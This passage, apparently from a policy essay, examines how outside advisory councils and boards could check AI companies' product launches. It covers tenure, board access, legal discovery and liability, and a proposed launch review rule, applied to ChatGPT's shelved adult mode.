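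For a launch, the reply has to come before the release, which Meta's 60-day deadline doesn't guarantee.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to write its record before acting. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. They think the most informative statistic is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a company that listens early should rarely need an emergency stop.

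The mathematicians who advised OpenAI are the best example of what publishing advice can achieve, because critics could compare their requests with the release within days. The torcetrapib committee had a larger effect while keeping its findings confidential. A launch council could similarly keep its advice private while the company decides and publish it afterwards.

### Reaching someone who can say no

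The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested support giving advisers a route to directors. Axon's case shows the risk of relying on access to the chief executive, who regularly attended the ethics board's meetings but announced the company's drones without consulting it. Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct line to the board of directors, ideally to a committee responsible for risk, but few AI companies seem to have one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety.

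Meta's Oversight Board is the best example of secure tenure. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, and Meta can't fire them. Drug companies generally pay the committees that monitor their trials, but Pfizer's committee still recommended stopping the company's drug. Advisers paid by the company can therefore be independent if they have strong evidence and a professional reputation to protect. Tenure matters more when the advice rests on judgement. Schuett and colleagues propose that members be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of their advice.

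### What reformers propose

*How to design an AI ethics board* covers five design choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Schuett and colleagues doubt that one design suits every company. The strongest version they describe is a separate legal entity whose contract obliges the company to follow its decisions, though the company could still break the contract and pay the penalty.

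Schuett and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which directors may override the advisory board if they can match its majority. If eight of twelve advisers opposed a launch, for example, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. Overruling the advisers would become harder as more of them agreed, and would take every director's vote if they were unanimous. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a powerful board.

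In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, call for AI companies to accept independent bodies that make some binding decisions and publish their reasons. Companies would have to respond publicly to both the decisions and the advice. Funding would be irrevocable, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms. By these standards, they find Anthropic's trust too secretive and insecure, because its governing agreement is not public and its trustees serve for only a year. However, directors chosen by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board.

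Yoshino and Lemos naturally think well of the model they belong to, and they concede that content moderation differs from AI governance.

In an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), the Oversight Board argued that overseers should be a diverse group, should not work in isolation and should be independent of the companies they oversee, according to Sina Finance (2026). Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that by July 2026 no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

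Other proposals would bring outsiders in before a public launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that an independent board make the final decision on whether a company may use a new model internally, though the company might still disband the board or overrule it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that outside assessors keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI companies and never accept payment that depends on their findings.

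Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for much less at first. A company would publish who can stop a release, when that arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. "We have not yet stopped anything" would be an acceptable answer. Contracts and laws would come later. This is the easiest proposal to adopt because a company can do it alone without slowing down. It could also change nothing if no outsider can stop a launch and the company is content to say so.

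### Should unelected experts have this much say?

The public elected neither the psychologists on OpenAI's council nor the company's executives, and adults might reasonably resent a panel that decides what they may read. OpenAI has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and has called for democratically accountable standards to replace those rules. Until such standards exist, advisers who can demand reasons and a second decision take less power from the public than a panel with a veto would.

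The choice of experts affects which harms get attention. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI governance. All four treated independent oversight as essential, but their priorities differed, and few people had signed more than one. A letter whose 84 signatories came mainly from the global majority (roughly, countries outside the West) stressed human rights and inequality, while AI companies' employees focused on competition and the pace of development. A company could get quite different advice on the same product depending on which of these two groups it chose its council from.

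#### Advisers who are captured or mistaken

Advisers may grow too fond of the company that appoints them. When Meta agreed to keep paying for the Oversight Board, Carozza, one of its co-chairs, praised "Meta's leadership in building and continuing to support" the board. The praise may be ordinary politeness, but it's awkward from someone whose job is to criticise Meta. After Meta changed its rules without consulting the board, a coalition of more than 250 civil society groups and advocates urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition thought Meta had abandoned "any pretense of oversight". But members also had a good reason to stay, because resigning would have ended the board's chance to review the new rules.

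An article in Just Security recommends several layers of oversight, including boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils. A company would find it harder to win over all of these groups than just one.

Independent experts can also be wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 planned launches would do serious harm, and that a council objects to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The share of its objections that are correct is

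$$\frac{8}{8+18} \approx 31\%$$

A council with a veto would block 18 harmless products to stop 8 harmful ones. That could be worthwhile if the harm is death, but not for many lesser harms. A council that can only force a review delays the harmless products by a few weeks, as long as the people reviewing its objections can tell good ones from bad. Publishing disagreements helps reviewers judge the objections, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to explain where they differ from each other and from the company's staff.

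#### Delay, secrets and blame

Delaying a launch can do harm, for example by leaving people in crisis without a feature that would help them for two months. But much of the delay comes from consulting the council only after engineers have finished and are waiting for an answer. Councils can also meet quickly. The Oversight Board's rules let it call a remote meeting with two days' notice, Schuett and colleagues note, though its published decisions can take months.

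Companies have some reason to worry about leaks, since the public learned of the dispute over adult mode from a newspaper. A council has less reason to leak its advice now if it knows it can publish it later. But too much secrecy is also risky. Korbak and colleagues, the safety employees OpenAI dismissed, deny being the source of a press leak and argue that freedom to work with outside experts without fear is "an essential safety mechanism".

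Executives might also use a council to share the blame, or take less care because someone else is checking. Schuett and colleagues think that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore attach one person's name to each decision. OpenAI's statement that "we remain responsible" doesn't identify anyone who would have to explain why adult mode went ahead.

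### Can ignoring advice get a company into legal trouble?

Directors of US companies rarely have to pay damages for a business decision that turns out badly. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, shareholders who accuse directors of failing to oversee the company generally have to show bad faith, either because the directors made no real effort to monitor a central risk or because they knowingly ignored warning signs. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2023, a Delaware court ruled that executives also have a duty of oversight.

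A council's written warning could be one of those warning signs, particularly if it predicts deaths or illegal conduct. Rejecting it would not by itself be bad faith. Directors who read the warning, question the experts and record their reasons are in a much better legal position than directors who never open it. A duty to respond may therefore protect directors even when they decide to launch.

People who say the company's product hurt them can also use an adviser's warning to help show that the company knew of the danger. In US lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. A confidentiality agreement with advisers doesn't prevent this, though a judge may keep the documents from the public. Advice that helps a company's lawyers give legal advice may be privileged, meaning that the company can withhold it. A psychologist's opinion on a product feature usually isn't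 privileged, and copying a lawyer into the email doesn't change that. The states suing Meta effectively used a briefing about experts' views on cosmetic surgery filters.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

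These powers may discourage companies from asking for advice. Hospitals faced a similar problem, so US states protected many internal reviews of doctors' mistakes from use in lawsuits. Lawmakers could do the same for AI safety advice. That might make experts and executives more candid, but it would also hide the kind of document that exposed Meta's decision on the filters. If a company must consult its council before every risky launch, it can't avoid creating a written record by not asking for advice.

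No US or EU law appears to require an AI company to consult outside experts before a launch. The EU's AI Act has a scientific panel, but according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the act gives independent experts only a limited role in supervising general-purpose models. The paper argues that outside evaluators still need enforceable rights to inspect models and contest findings. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

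A federal framework gives the US government early access to advanced models. Its terms were still confidential when a coalition asked for their release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Government officials carry out this review and do not have to consult a psychologist. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks work, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The bill concerns catastrophic risks, so it might never apply to a product like adult mode.

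### A launch review rule

A company could adopt most of the useful features without waiting for a law. This is one possible rule:

> Each month, the company sends its advisory council a list of planned launches. A review begins if a launch could plausibly contribute to death, sexual harm to children or severe emotional dependence, or if three members ask for one. Within 5 days, a named executive gives the council the test results, including failures and error rates for each age group, the planned safeguards, and the results that would make the company postpone or cancel. The council then has 21 days to advise in writing, and the executive has 14 days to answer each recommendation with reasons. If two-thirds of the members still object, they have 5 days to refer the launch to the directors' safety committee, which must hear them in person and approve or stop the launch within 15 days. The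 deadlines pause if the executive's information is incomplete. Until the review ends, the company may not launch the product or announce a launch date. The council may publish its advice and the company's answers 30 days after the final decision, leaving out personal information and details that would help attackers.

A disputed launch would take up to 60 days and an undisputed one up to 45. The monthly list stops a company from avoiding review by privately deciding that a product is harmless. Urgent safety fixes would need an exemption, because the rule could otherwise delay a repair that the council wanted.

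### Adult mode under the rule

Suppose that the review of ChatGPT's adult mode had begun on 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced its council.

| Step | Deadline under the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data package | 19 October | OpenAI has not said what test results the council saw |
| Written advice | 9 November | Members objected at a briefing in January |
| Written answer | 23 November | OpenAI said it was going ahead and published no reasons |
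| Referral to directors | 28 November | No public sign of one |
| Directors' decision | 13 December | OpenAI shelved the project in late March |
| Publication | 12 January | The press reported the objection in mid-March |

The full review would have ended in time for OpenAI's original December launch date, so the rule need not have delayed the launch. But it would have kept Altman from promising that date in October, leaving OpenAI free to drop the idea without breaking a public promise.

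The data package might have delayed the launch. OpenAI did not start rolling out its age prediction system until January, and if it had no reliable error rates in October, the clock would have stopped until it did. OpenAI would also have had to state in advance what error rate it would accept. If it had chosen 1%, the system would have been at twelve times the limit at the stage when it mistook 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI could have chosen 15% instead, but its advisers would have seen the figure and could have objected.

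OpenAI could not simply have told its council that it was going ahead, as The Decoder reports it did. A named executive would have had to explain in writing why the risks of dependence and of minors gaining access were acceptable. A unanimous council would have met the two-thirds threshold for referring the launch to the directors, who would then have had to decide, even if they did not normally treat emotional dependence as a safety matter.

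If the council's members could have referred adult mode to OpenAI's directors, the directors might still have approved it, perhaps with strict identity checks. OpenAI might also have appointed a more agreeable council to begin with. The members might have written more cautiously than they spoke, knowing that lawyers could one day read their advice. The project might have failed anyway, because engineers could not stop the model from producing illegal scenarios and investors saw little profit in it.

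The Next Web took OpenAI's retreat as a sign that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent were beginning to correct the company, but questioned whether they would do so reliably. Investors disliked adult mode partly because they expected it to make little money. The rule would be most useful for an equally risky product that investors supported.
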